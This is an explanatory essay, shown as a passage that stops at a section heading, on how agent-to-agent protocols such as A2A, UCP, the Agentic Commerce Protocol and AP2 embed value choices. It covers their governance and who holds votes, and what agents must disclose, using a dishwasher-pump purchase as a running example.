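# Value Choices Built into Agent-to-Agent Communication Protocols

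## What agent protocols do and how they can carry value choices

Agent communication protocols are published standards that let AI agents from different companies deal with one another. They set rules for the form, order and meaning of messages, as email standards do for mail programs. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching, negotiating or buying, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Google published the best-known agent protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. A2A has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation body, since August 2026, and several standards for shopping and payment have developed around it.

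Suppose a dishwasher breaks, and its owner asks an AI assistant to get a new pump by Friday for no more than £60. The assistant finds a parts dealer that has its own agent. The two agents exchange messages about the model number, stock and delivery. The dealer's agent offers the pump at £52, and the assistant accepts. The agents' principals, the owner and the dealer, wanted different things. The owner would rather have paid less, and the dealer would have liked to know that the owner was willing to pay up to £60.

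Now suppose the dealer has one pump left and another customer's agent asks for it in the same minute. If the dealer's software sells to whichever order arrives first, it runs a queue. A queue is an aggregation mechanism, which is a procedure that turns several people's differing preferences into one outcome. Votes and auctions are others, and the pump might well have gone to the other kitchen in an auction. Quite possibly nobody at the dealer picked the queue. In that case it is a default, meaning what happens when nobody chooses otherwise, including when a protocol doesn't specify a rule.

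### One A2A exchange, step by step

In A2A, the owner's assistant is the client and the dealer's agent is the server, or remote agent. The client first fetches the dealer's Agent Card, a machine-readable file at a fixed path on the dealer's web domain. The card lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to sign in. Google Cloud's developer reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, marks eight entries as required, including a name, a description and a list of skills. The entry for the company behind the agent is optional. The skills matter most commercially, because other agents use them to decide where to send work. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), likens the sample requests under each skill to product copy.

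The client then signs in, using credentials obtained outside the protocol, and sends a message asking for the pump by Friday. The server can answer a trivial question with a single reply. For anything longer, it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier, and the client follows the task's state. If nothing goes wrong, the task moves from submitted to working to completed.

The dealer's agent will often need more information, such as a serial number. It then moves the task to "input required" and attaches a question. The standard, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, gives the example of a client that asks for a flight without naming any cities. The server pauses the task and asks where the traveller is flying from and to. The client replies with San Francisco and New York under the same task identifier, and the work can continue. A similar pause, "auth required", applies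 when the agent cannot continue until someone signs in or grants a permission.

A task can end in four ways. Completed means it succeeded, failed means it ended in an error, and canceled means it stopped before completion. Rejected means the remote agent decided not to do the work, either at the outset or partway through, and the field for an explanation is optional. The client cannot reopen a finished task. Sending it another message produces an error, so the client has to start a new task. A successful task returns its result as an artifact, A2A's word for an output such as a document or a block of structured data. Here the artifact would be an order confirmation.

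By default, a client's call stays open until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this reasonable for a five-second answer but a poor fit for a twenty-minute research job. For longer work, the client can check back at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates, or give the server an address for notifications.

A2A was designed for agents that are opaque to one another. The owner's assistant, as the client, cannot see the model, memory, tools or plan of the dealer's agent, so it cannot tell whether that agent checked one warehouse or ten. Under the A2A Protocol specification, the remote agent, here the dealer's, also determines which messages stay in the task's history, and clients must not treat messages as a reliable channel for critical information. If the dealer's agent wrote on Tuesday that the pump would fit, the owner's assistant should have kept its own copy, because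 the task's history may not include that message.

### The protocols around A2A

A2A's core data format has no field for a price, a basket or a payment. Other standards define those fields and how an agent connects to its tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent reach tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* uses a retail example to show how MCP's role differs from A2A's. A shop's inventory agent uses MCP to look up stock levels in a database, and when something runs low, the shop's order agent uses A2A to place an order with a supplier's agent.

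Google, Shopify and several retailers began the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026. It lets an agent find a merchant's products, fill a basket, pay and follow the order without custom software for that merchant, as Rijo explains in *Explaining UCP* (2026). The Agentic Commerce Protocol is a rival standard for much the same job; Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* names Stripe, OpenAI and Meta as its creators. It is unrelated to IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in August 2025. Under both shopping standards, the shop can remain the merchant of record, the business that is legally the seller and handles refunds and disputed charges. UCP's *Universal Commerce* advertises this under the heading "Businesses at the center", while the Agentic Commerce Protocol is advertised to AI companies on its website as a way to sell "without becoming the merchant of record".

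The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also started by Google, adds proof that a user authorised an agent's payment. The proof consists of mandates, which are signed digital records of what the user authorised the agent to buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of using them. If the dishwasher's owner is at the screen, they review and approve the final basket. If not, the owner signs limits beforehand (this pump, £60 at most), and the assistant later signs a purchase that the dealer and the payment firms can check against those limits.

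UCP treats AP2 as an optional extension that agents can declare and use without changing the core standard. UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires the user to finalise the purchase by hand unless the parties support the AP2 extension. AP2's question-and-answer page recommends that merchants who want to sell inside Google's AI Mode and Gemini use UCP, and add AP2 for purchases made in the user's absence.

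These standards are at very different stages of adoption. In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Just 26 sites have adopted UCP, according to a caption in Rijo's September explainer. None of these numbers measures how many purchases agents make. Software teams' automated systems account for many downloads, and an organisation can back a standard without using it much. The field also isn't settling on one standard for commerce. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for a winner, since there probably won't be one.

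### How a technical rule carries a value choice

People suspected that technical rules have political effects long before AI agents existed. In the 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines and structures can settle matters that a community would otherwise have fought over openly. In one of Winner's examples, California's mechanical tomato harvester made picking cheaper, but only large farms could afford it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, without anyone needing to intend it. This example is a better guide to protocols than Winner's more famous one, the low parkway bridges that Robert Moses supposedly built to keep buses, and so poorer New Yorkers, away from Long Island's beaches. Later scholars have challenged that story. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal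 scholar Lawrence Lessig extended the idea to software, arguing that a network's design constrains people's behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets, so design choices deserve the kind of scrutiny people give to laws.

Most parts of agent protocols involve no value choice, or none worth arguing about. For instance, an Agent Card lists the technical channels through which an agent accepts messages, and the client takes the first one it can use. Since all the channels have to work alike, their order makes little difference to anyone. The rules that do affect people's interests do so by requiring something, making something easy, or leaving something out.

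When a shop marks a warning as a "disclosure", UCP requires the company running the buyer's assistant (which UCP calls the platform) to show the warning next to the item it concerns, and not to hide, collapse or automatically dismiss it. The worked example is an allergen notice for a set of nut butters. A platform that cannot show the notice properly must send the buyer to the shop's own page. This rule puts a shopper's allergy ahead of a platform's interest in a short, clean checkout. That is a value judgement, though one few people would object to, and it applies to every platform that follows the standard.

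The same feature shows how a protocol makes one choice easier than another. If the shop leaves the relevant field empty, the warning counts as an ordinary notice, which the platform must display but may put in a pop-up that the buyer can dismiss. Shops are supposed to mark allergen warnings as disclosures, but if a small shop's developer overlooks the field, the shop's customers get the weaker version even though nobody chose it. The opposite default would pin every trivial warning to the screen, and people would stop reading them. The current default settles this trade-off in favour of an uncluttered screen for every shop that leaves the field empty.

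Omissions are harder to spot. The AP2 text explains in detail how mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw and agreed to, but it treats the use of that evidence in resolving disputes, and the rules for keeping and retrieving it, as out of scope. If the dealer sends the wrong pump and refuses a refund, who ends up with the money depends on the dealer's terms, the card network's rules and consumer law. Where those leave gaps, the advantage tends to go to whoever holds the records and drafted the contract, which is seldom the buyer. There may have been good reason to leave this out, since courts and card networks already handle disputes and a payment standard could easily make things worse. Still, the omission leaves disputes to parties who already have power over them.

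### Conflicts that loyal agents cannot settle

Even perfectly loyal agents would leave the price in the dishwasher case unsettled. Suppose the assistant never misreads the owner's wishes or favours a dealer that pays its maker, and the dealer's agent is equally loyal. If the owner would pay up to £60 and the dealer would accept anything above £40, every price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale. The owner's assistant will push for a lower price and the dealer's agent for a higher one, so something else has to fix it, perhaps who makes the first offer, who can wait longer, or who has learned more about the other side. Similarly, if two perfectly loyal assistants both want the last pump in stock, their loyalty cannot determine which owner goes without.

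Even if every agent is faultless, something therefore has to settle conflicts between principals. The protocol may do this, since it can fix the order of messages, what each side has to reveal, and what happens when time runs out. A UCP checkout, for example, expires after six hours unless the shop sets another limit. The outcome could instead depend mainly on the dealer's stock software, a marketplace's terms, consumer law or bargaining strength.

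The protocols differ in how much they prescribe. Under UCP, the business sets the status of the checkout at every stage and determines the currency. UCP's draft general guidelines also have the business determine which optional capabilities are active, from those that both sides advertise. These rules divide authority between business and platform for every business that adopts the standard. A2A more often leaves decisions to the operator. Each agent's operator defines who may see which tasks and may set different rate limits for different tiers of user.

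A sceptic can fairly object that shops controlled their own checkouts before agents arrived, and that writing this control into a standard may change nothing for the buyer. This objection suggests testing any claim about a protocol's influence by comparing what the buyer and seller get with what they would have got under a different workable rule, or with no shared rule. The comparison is easy for the allergen warning, because a different default would show the shopper a different screen. It is much less clear that A2A's rules affect the price of the pump at all. The core format has no price field, so any effect would have to come indirectly, through what the two agents disclose and which dealers the assistant finds.

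## Who writes the protocols and how their decisions reach users

Nineteen companies hold the seats on the four bodies that shape these protocols: A2A's steering committee, the governing board of the AAIF, UCP's Tech Council, and the small group that maintains the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Eight of the companies sit on more than one body, and no consumer organisation sits on any. Companies without a seat can also have some power, because a rule does nothing for users until a company builds it into software, and a company without a seat can sometimes do that.

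### A2A's steering committee

In March 2026 A2A's steering committee had eight seats. The project's charter, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, gives them to Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each company appoints one employee and can replace that person when it likes.

The eight-member committee oversees A2A's technical direction and releases. Members try to reach consensus before voting. Each has one vote, so Google, which started A2A, cannot pass a rule by itself. A meeting needs at least four members present, and most decisions require a majority of those present, so three companies can pass a rule if only four or five members attend. An electronic vote requires a majority of the whole committee, which is five. When all eight members attend a meeting, any four can block a proposal.

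Anyone may contribute code or propose a change on GitHub, where the project keeps its files, and the committee intends its meetings to be open to the public. But only maintainers can change the files directly, and only the committee can appoint maintainers.

The charter describes the company seats as a "startup phase" and gives the committee 18 months from the project's inception to settle on a lasting composition, perhaps by election. If inception means June 2025, when the Linux Foundation took the project over from Google, the 18 months end in December 2026. The eight companies will therefore decide who succeeds them, by almost any method, and they may also pick a different date.

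A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in August seems to have changed none of this. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues for neutral governance but announces no change to A2A's seats or votes. A2A already had a neutral host in the Linux Foundation, which the AAIF is part of. The move did put A2A alongside MCP, under a board whose members pay for their seats.

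### What AAIF membership buys

The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page lists four tiers. The higher figure in each pair applies to organisations that do not yet belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Seats and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 or $370,000 | A guaranteed board seat; only eight places, none available |
| Gold | $200,000 or $220,000 | The right to nominate someone for a shared, elected board seat |
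| Silver | From $5,000 or $10,000 for the smallest firms to $75,000 or $95,000 for the largest | The right to nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No votes and no board seat |

The eight Platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to NinjaTech AI, a company that has joined the foundation. Each also has a representative on the Technical Committee. A newcomer cannot buy a guaranteed seat while those eight stay. The most it can get is a share in the Gold seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify took in January, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley chairs the board and works for AWS.

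The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members by October. Eight of them, fewer than 3%, hold eight of the nine board seats described here. An earlier version of the foundation's membership page, *Members*, listed influence over the budget and "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" among the Platinum benefits.

Companies are fairly open about why they pay for membership. SAP became a Gold member within days of the foundation's launch. Fempel (2026) explains in *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation* that the rules are taking shape now, and that it is better to take part from the start than to catch up later.

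Paying $350,000 does not directly buy a vote on how agents communicate. The Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications to join, but each project then runs under its own rules, which differ considerably. MCP reserves no seats for companies. Its maintainers take part as individuals, and a few lead maintainers have the final say, an arrangement the project itself compares to a benevolent dictatorship. A2A's charter gives eight companies one vote each. The Agentic AI Foundation's August announcement describes the projects as governed "in the same way and in the same place", but these differences make "in the same way" hard to accept.

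The dues do buy members a say in which protocols the foundation accepts and what it works on. The board has set up seven working groups, including one on agentic commerce and one on identity and trust. The groups draft proposals for the board and the Technical Committee.

A number of public bodies and charities have joined the Agentic AI Foundation, mostly without votes. Twelve Associate members joined in the quarter to May, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) describes that intake as including national laboratories, government agencies and universities. Another 18 followed in the quarter to October. The Gates Foundation joined that autumn as a Gold member, so a non-profit that can afford Gold membership can have a share in a board seat.

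### UCP's Tech Council

UCP has its own council, outside the AAIF, which reviews proposed changes and steers the standard's technical direction. On 24 April 2026, the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe were joining the founding members, Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair.

It is less clear how many votes each company has. Rijo describes the expansion as filling ten of a possible sixteen seats. A vendor that sells tools for checking UCP shops went through the project's list of maintainers and counted sixteen people: four from Google, four from Shopify and one from each of the other eight companies. The two accounts are consistent if Rijo's ten are companies and the sixteen are people. The vendor isn't wholly reliable, since it wrongly reported that the five newcomers had joined without a press release, but its ten companies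 match the official ten.

If the vendor's count is right, each person has one vote, and a proposal needs a majority, Google and Shopify can block any proposal by voting together, but they need one more vote to pass one. Amazon has one of the sixteen votes. In A2A, by contrast, no company has more than one seat. The same vendor says the Tech Council's seats rotate every six months, so its membership may have changed in October. Another vendor's page, xpay's *UCP*, also lists a Governance Council alongside the Tech Council, but this second council is not in the April announcement.

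Some members had awkward histories with the standard they now help run. Amazon had blocked AI bots from Google, OpenAI and others in August 2025 and had since written its own policy for visiting agents. Stripe had co-developed the competing Agentic Commerce Protocol. PPC Land (2026) interprets Amazon's arrival as a way to gain a say in a standard that could shape how outside agents deal with every retailer, without giving up its own shopping tools. That seems right, and it would explain Stripe's membership too, since a company that can't tell which standard will win has good reason to join both.

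As the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) spreads to other industries, more companies are drafting its rules. Its documentation credits the lodging section to Google, Amadeus, Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton, Marriott and Trip.com, and the food section to Google, DoorDash, Square, Toast and Uber Eats. Google is the only company on both lists. The food group includes delivery apps and restaurant software suppliers, but no restaurants or courier representatives.

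### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's maintainers

The rival shopping standard has the smallest group in charge. Its website credits Stripe and OpenAI. Stripe's documentation also names Meta as a builder, and xpay's *ACP* lists all three as founding maintainers and members of a steering committee. Two other vendors, Eco and Anglera, name only OpenAI and Stripe. Meta may have joined later, or the vendors' pages may be out of date. Changes go through a formal proposal process, and Anglera notes that the project treats a move to a neutral foundation as a future step.

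The Agentic Commerce Protocol shows that it matters who writes a standard. Its maintainers declared request signing out of scope, so the protocol has no shared method for it. An assistant instead presents a token, a kind of digital pass, which OpenAI typically issues for ChatGPT's traffic, and a merchant can also issue its own. Each platform has to check for itself that a request really came from the named assistant. UCP's designers wrote signatures into the standard, so a new assistant can publish its keys and approach a shop without registering first, though the shop may still turn it away.

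xpay would like the Agentic Commerce Protocol to follow UCP and is preparing a proposal. So far the only contribution it lists is a correction to the project's introductory file. On another question, how long a shop should remember an order request so as not to process it twice, xpay notes that a steering committee member from Stripe has shown willingness to sponsor a change. An outsider can draft whatever it likes. Getting it adopted is a good deal easier with a friend on the committee.

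### Who sits in several rooms, and who in none

The table lists every company with a seat on more than one body, followed by groups that have an obvious stake but no vote. Membership is as of March for A2A's committee and April for UCP's council. The seat numbers for UCP come from the vendor.

| | A2A committee | AAIF board | UCP Tech Council | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 seat | 1 seat | 4 seats | None |
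| Microsoft | 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | None |
| Amazon (including AWS) | 1 seat | 1 seat, and the chair | 1 seat | None |
| Salesforce | 1 seat | None | 1 seat | None |
| Shopify | None | The shared Gold seat | 4 seats | None |
| OpenAI | None | 1 seat | None | Maintainer |
| Stripe | None | None | 1 seat | Maintainer |
| Meta | None | None | 1 seat | Maintainer, by some accounts |
| Shoppers | None | None | None | None |
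| Small independent shops | None | None | None of their own | None |
| Consumer groups, universities, governments | None | Free membership without a vote | None | None |

Small shops have the best claim to indirect representation, because Shopify and Etsy make their money from independent sellers and would suffer if UCP drove those sellers away. But the platforms also charge sellers fees and compete to keep them, so platforms and sellers have different interests on questions such as how easily a shop can move to another platform. A potter on Etsy who dislikes a UCP rule can complain to Etsy or leave, but has no vote on the rule.

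Shoppers are in an even weaker position. In UCP, the shop and the company running the assistant each publish a profile of what they support, but the shopper has no profile. If a shopper cares more about easy returns than loyalty points, that preference enters the standard only if Google or another platform thinks it is worth pushing for.

### One release, from proposal to default

A change to UCP begins as a pull request, a proposed edit to the project's public files. The Tech Council discusses it at a weekly meeting and votes, and approved edits go into a dated release. The release of 8 April 2026 included more than 60 of them, the most since the launch, according to eCommerceNews New Zealand. It added shopping baskets, catalogue search, signed messages, discounts before checkout, and signals to help merchants spot fraud. The council that approved it had five companies on it. Amazon, Meta,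 Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined 16 days after the release.

Discount codes, for example, previously took effect at checkout. Under the April version, a dealer can apply them to the basket, so an assistant comparing two sellers of the same pump can see both reduced prices before starting to buy from either. This helps buyers, as well as dealers with high list prices but generous discounts.

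This feature works only where the shop and the assistant both support it, so somebody still had to update the shops after the release came out. Shopify, which runs the software for its merchants, moved all of its shops to the April version in four days, according to the vendor that counted the council's seats. The vendor's crawler then found that 99.4% of the stores it had verified were on the new version.

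That vendor's April survey covered 4,024 stores, which seems inconsistent with the 26 sites in Rijo's caption. Perhaps the caption counts businesses that built a UCP connection themselves, while the crawler counts every shop with a profile, including shops whose profile Shopify supplies. If so, most of these merchants never chose UCP, let alone the April version. Shopify voted on the rules and then installed them on its merchants' behalf. Many merchants will be glad of this, since keeping up with a standard that changes every few months is tedious, but it means the default for thousands of shops came from one company's update schedule.

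An update on this scale also puts pressure on assistant developers, because UCP matches versions exactly. An assistant that supports only the January version can work with an updated shop only if that shop also advertises the January version. UCP's April specification recommends that shops supporting older versions publish separate profiles for them, but a shop may drop those versions. The developer of a small assistant therefore has to follow Shopify's timetable or lose access to some Shopify shops.

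Google has similar leverage on the buyer's side. A feature that Gemini doesn't support stays inactive in Gemini, however many shops offer it. Rijo reports that in May Google moved UCP checkout from AI Mode, its chat-style search, into ordinary search results, so shoppers can now encounter the protocol just by looking something up. Google also announced an extension to Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom.

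The company that ships a product makes the choices that a protocol leaves open. Huawei, for example, has made A2A the link between Celia, the assistant built into its phones, and other companies' apps, with Tencent's WeChat among the first big apps to connect. Huawei has no seat on A2A's committee, though the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists it among the Gold members that joined in February. It can still decide how A2A works for everyone who talks to Celia.

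### What the council put first

The vendor also reviewed the minutes of six council meetings held between 6 March and 17 April. The council discussed identity linking more than any other topic. Identity linking lets a user authorise an assistant to act through the user's existing account with a shop, giving it access to saved details, member prices and loyalty points. At the 17 April meeting, members discussed whether these permissions should form a flat list or a nested one, and favoured the flat list. Only three of the 4,024 surveyed stores offered identity linking at that point.

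The council also regularly discussed loyalty schemes. It limited its loyalty extension to simple cases to ship it sooner. Work on returns, described in the minutes of 17 April as "incredibly complicated", moved more slowly, and an extension proposed in February was still under review. eCommerceNews New Zealand gives much the same account of the loyalty work, but its article is so close to the vendor's that it adds little independent support.

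The standard's later history is better evidence, and it is consistent with this. By September the specification included identity linking and a loyalty extension, but Rijo's list of extensions has none for returns. The Universal Commerce Protocol's roadmap includes further work on member benefits and "native cross-sell and upsell modules", which would let shops suggest extra purchases. It doesn't mention returns by name. UCP can record a refund once a shop has made one, and xpay lists full and partial refunds among its capabilities. But this doesn't give assistants a common way to ask whether a pump can be returned, by when, and who pays the postage.

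The council of sellers and platforms may have been protecting its own interests, since loyalty schemes and upselling bring in revenue and returns cost money. But the engineers' explanation is also plausible. Return rules vary by shop, product and country, and a careless standard could lead an assistant to promise a refund that the shop doesn't owe. Loyalty points also have value for shoppers, and the council did trim the loyalty work when it became unwieldy, so it wasn't sparing sellers' projects from the same treatment. Evidence of bias would be a workable returns proposal that the members turned down, but the reported minutes contain no such example.

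The delay inconveniences users whatever the motive. Until the council reaches an agreement, each shop's own returns procedure applies. An assistant may be able to buy the pump in seconds but have to send its owner to a web form to return it.

### The case for calling this neutral

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) argues for neutrality on the grounds that A2A's backers include direct competitors, who would be unlikely to build on a protocol that one of them controlled. An essay on the foundation's site states the broader principle as "openness preserves choice, governance prevents capture". There is evidence that neutral governance works between vendors. In January, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are close competitors, released a joint MCP extension that displays dashboards and forms inside a chat, and both ChatGPT and Claude support it. Nalley credits MCP's move to the foundation for this collaboration.

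The features that people cite as evidence of neutrality mostly concern fairness to rival vendors, which is different from fairness to both vendors and their customers. A feature matters to people other than vendors only if it lets them block a rule or set a default.

Both shopping standards use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and reuse the code. A consumer group could, for example, copy UCP and add a 30-day right of return. It couldn't keep the name of UCP's checkout feature, because UCP reserves names beginning with "dev.ucp" for the Tech Council. Platforms must also reject a feature if its technical definition comes from a web domain that doesn't match its name. The group could publish its version under its own name without permission, but this wouldn't change UCP's default, and the new feature would work only where a shop and an assistant had both added it.

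The threat to copy a project can still restrain the people who run it. In late 2014, contributors to Node.js, a widely used programming tool, grew tired of one company, Joyent, controlling it and launched a rival version called io.js. The two reunited the following year under a foundation with broader governance. But those contributors had written much of the code. Shopify or Google could make a similar threat against UCP that others would have to take seriously, though a consumer group would find that harder.

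Public minutes and open meetings shift less power than the licences do, but they are worth having. Outsiders know about the stalled returns extension because UCP publishes its minutes. The AAIF's Technical Committee meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch or see the recordings. A2A's committee posts recordings too. A journalist or regulator could use these records to embarrass a company that blocked something popular. However, observers can't vote, and a volunteer probably doesn't have the time that a vendor's staff have to follow several committees every fortnight.

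Non-voting members have a larger role in the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups, which all tiers can join. In February, Nalley wrote that Platinum and Gold members chaired the groups, and the current membership page lists Silver members as eligible too. Associates may propose new groups, subject to approval. In a recent appeal to members, the foundation said it wants them "holding the pen". A university could use a working group to put a draft consumer safeguard before the board, but the board couldn't simply write it into the protocols, because A2A has its own committee and UCP is outside the foundation.

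Whoever writes the protocols, a shop can leave an optional UCP feature out of its profile, and under the Agentic Commerce Protocol it can refuse a particular agent or a single transaction. AI platforms can also decide which shops to admit. On its Agentic Commerce Protocol site, Stripe warns merchants that adopting the protocol won't get them listed automatically and that selling through ChatGPT requires an application. Shoppers can switch assistants, but they can only choose among bundles that companies have already put together.

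People outside the committees have tried to be heard. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* describes a public discussion that the organisation and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab held with some of the designers soon after the first payment and shopping standards appeared. A webinar may well persuade the designers who attend, but the organisers have no recourse if it doesn't.

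New standards keep appearing, often from the same companies. In October 2026 Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, which it is developing with Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others. It covers how a customer's agent finds a company, signs in and starts a session. The customer will choose between read-only and write access, and the company will decide what the agent can do from there. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects most customers to accept whatever settings the designers recommend, "so the default effectively becomes the standard". Neely advises executives to find out who sets those terms and whether they can change without notice before signing up.

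## What agents must, may and need not tell each other

When the dishwasher owner's assistant contacts the parts dealer, each has information the other could use. The dealer knows its margin, its real stock and whether a manufacturer pays it to push a particular brand. The assistant knows that the owner will pay up to £60, and perhaps a good deal about the household. The protocols require them to disclose almost none of this. Most disclosure is optional, and UCP lists many things the buyer's assistant may tell the shop.

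### What an Agent Card has to contain

According to Google Cloud, an A2A Agent Card must include the agent's name, description and skills, a version number, the addresses where the agent accepts messages, the optional features it supports, and its default input and output formats. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords. A dealer could meet all these requirements without revealing which company runs the agent. If it fills in the optional company entry, it must give a name and a web address. It may also sign the card cryptographically, which lets a client check that nobody has altered it.

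Google Cloud's *AgentCard* sets out a shortened card that one of Google's own products uses. It has five entries, and none is for the company.

The requirements apply only to the agent that accepts work. The owner's assistant, as the client, doesn't need a card, so the dealer's agent has to learn about the assistant from its sign-in credentials and messages. Every message carries a role, either "user" for the client or "agent" for the server. An assistant buying a pump and a rival dealer's software checking prices would both appear as "user".

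Anyone can read the ordinary card. An operator may also offer an "extended" card to callers who have signed in, and the dealer might use it to show trade customers a bulk-ordering skill. Both cards have the same fields and the operator chooses what to put in them, so signing in doesn't entitle a caller to any particular extra information. The software company Vectara returns the same card whether or not the caller has signed in, according to its *A2A Protocol*.

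A February 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, which develops many internet standards, criticizes the public card for exposing all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who looks. It proposes a card that reveals only the capabilities relevant to the caller. The draft was due to expire on 1 September, and the card format Google documents has no such feature.

### The case for opacity, and its price

Once agents have found each other, the principle of "opaque execution" in the A2A Protocol specification lets them keep their plans, memory and tools private. An agent can still describe its plan in a message if its operator wants it to.

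Opacity protects the dealer, whose agent may hold supplier prices and discount rules that a competitor could extract by posing as a customer. The agent's memory may also contain other customers' addresses and orders. A firm that had to open all of this to every caller would probably not put an agent online. Opacity also protects the assistant's owner, because the assistant can keep the £60 limit private, along with the owner's emails and past purchases.

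Whoever has to rely on the answer is worse off. If the dealer's agent recommends the £52 pump over a compatible one at £38, the assistant can't see whether it compared the two for quality or sorted them by profit. The assistant can ask, but it can't verify the reply either. A better option is to check the recommendation by getting other quotes or looking up the part number in the manufacturer's list. This works well for pumps but badly for a repair diagnosis or insurance advice, where the buyer may not be able to judge the quality even afterwards.

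### Four things an agent need not reveal

How far the assistant trusts the dealer's agent should depend on whom that agent serves, who pays it, whether it earns a commission, and what it will do with the information it receives. A2A's card has no field for any of these. An operator could volunteer the answers in the card's description, in the free-form data that can accompany a message, or through an extension.

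Extensions give the server an advantage because it can mark one as required, and clients must then comply. The dealer could use this to insist that every assistant name its principal. The assistant has no card, so it can't set a matching condition and can only go to another dealer.

UCP requires more disclosure, at least about the companies involved. The assistant's company must publish a profile listing its UCP version, its services and the payment methods it supports, and must send the profile's address with every request. This tells the shop whose assistant it is dealing with, but the company doesn't have to include who pays it in the profile. UCP is also a little better on the use of data, because the shop must supply links at checkout for the buyer to see, such as one to its privacy policy. These links are optional at the basket stage, when the assistant may already have sent the shop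 a postcode and a description of what the buyer wants.

Of these fields, attribution is the closest to a commission. It holds advertising campaign identifiers and click IDs, which help the shop work out which advert or referral led to the sale, and the order keeps a copy. The assistant's company could therefore earn a referral fee on the pump with the dealer's knowledge, and the field's definition doesn't require either company to tell the owner about it.

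AP2 can prove that the owner authorised a purchase, but the agent may still have picked the dealer that pays its maker most.

A required field for commissions would help even though it wouldn't guarantee honest answers, because a regulator or court can act more easily on a false statement than on a blank field.

### Keeping a spending limit private

AP2 has stricter privacy rules for the limits that a user signs in advance. The assistant must show each checker only the limits needed to verify the current purchase.

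AP2 does this with a signed format called SD-JWT. In place of each hideable limit, the signed mandate contains a digital fingerprint calculated from the limit and a random number. To reveal a limit, the assistant sends the dealer the limit and its random number, and the dealer checks that they produce the signed fingerprint. The limits that the assistant holds back stay unreadable. Without the random numbers, the dealer could work out those limits by calculating fingerprints for £50, £51, £52 and so on until one matched.

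Suppose the owner has authorised a pump and, separately, a set of hoses. A dealer selling only the pump need not see the limit on the hoses. Whether it needs to see the £60 ceiling on the pump depends on which mandate contains that ceiling. Under AP2, the dealer checks the basket mandate and the payment firms check the payment mandate. If the ceiling is in the payment mandate, the dealer need not see it. If it is in the basket mandate, the dealer has to check it and so learns it, though only after signing its own price. The dealer could still reject the order and quote £59 the next time.

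The rule also depends on the assistant's judgement. AP2 does not yet have a standard way for a dealer to request particular limits, so the assistant has to work out from each basket which limits to reveal.

### What UCP lets an assistant send to a shop

AP2's protection covers only the mandate, and the assistant may have given the shop much the same information through UCP before presenting one. The fields below are all optional.

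| Field | What it can hold | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Country, region, postcode, language, currency and the buyer's intent in free text | Should not identify the buyer; the shop may use it to set prices |
| Eligibility claims (part of context) | Claims to benefits, such as gold loyalty status or being a student | Must not identify the buyer; the shop may adjust prices provisionally |
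| Signals | IP address, browser or device description, other risk data | Must come from the assistant's company or a verifiable third party, never from the buyer's own say-so |
| Attribution | Campaign identifiers and click IDs | The order keeps a copy |

UCP's *Schema Reference* gives "looking for a gift under $50" as an example for the intent field. An assistant that followed this example would tell the dealer about the £60 limit before the dealer had quoted a price. A search filter for pumps under £60 would have much the same effect. Hiding the limit in the mandate afterwards would achieve nothing, because the dealer would already know it.

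The field is justified because a shop can't recommend something durable for outdoor use unless it knows that the buyer wants this. UCP also suggests that assistants start with coarse information and add detail later. But if an assistant leaves context out, the price still takes location into account, because the shop estimates the buyer's location from the IP address at the basket stage instead.

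Eligibility claims are better protected. A student can claim a discount without giving a name, and the shop must verify the claim at checkout, so a false claim should fail. The shop still learns that the customer is a student.

The signals exist to catch fraud, so the buyer can't supply them, because a thief would lie. In UCP's draft guidelines, platforms provide them for catalogue searches and baskets as well as checkouts, so a shop can receive an IP address while the buyer is still browsing. An example in the draft includes a risk score of 0.95 alongside the address. The field's definition gives its purpose as authorisation and abuse prevention, but doesn't forbid other uses. UCP does set such limits elsewhere. In a search for nearby branches, for instance, the shop must not infer the centre of the search area from the buyer's IP address.

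The April version already included the context and signals fields, with the same wording, according to UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026).

### Signing in through an assistant

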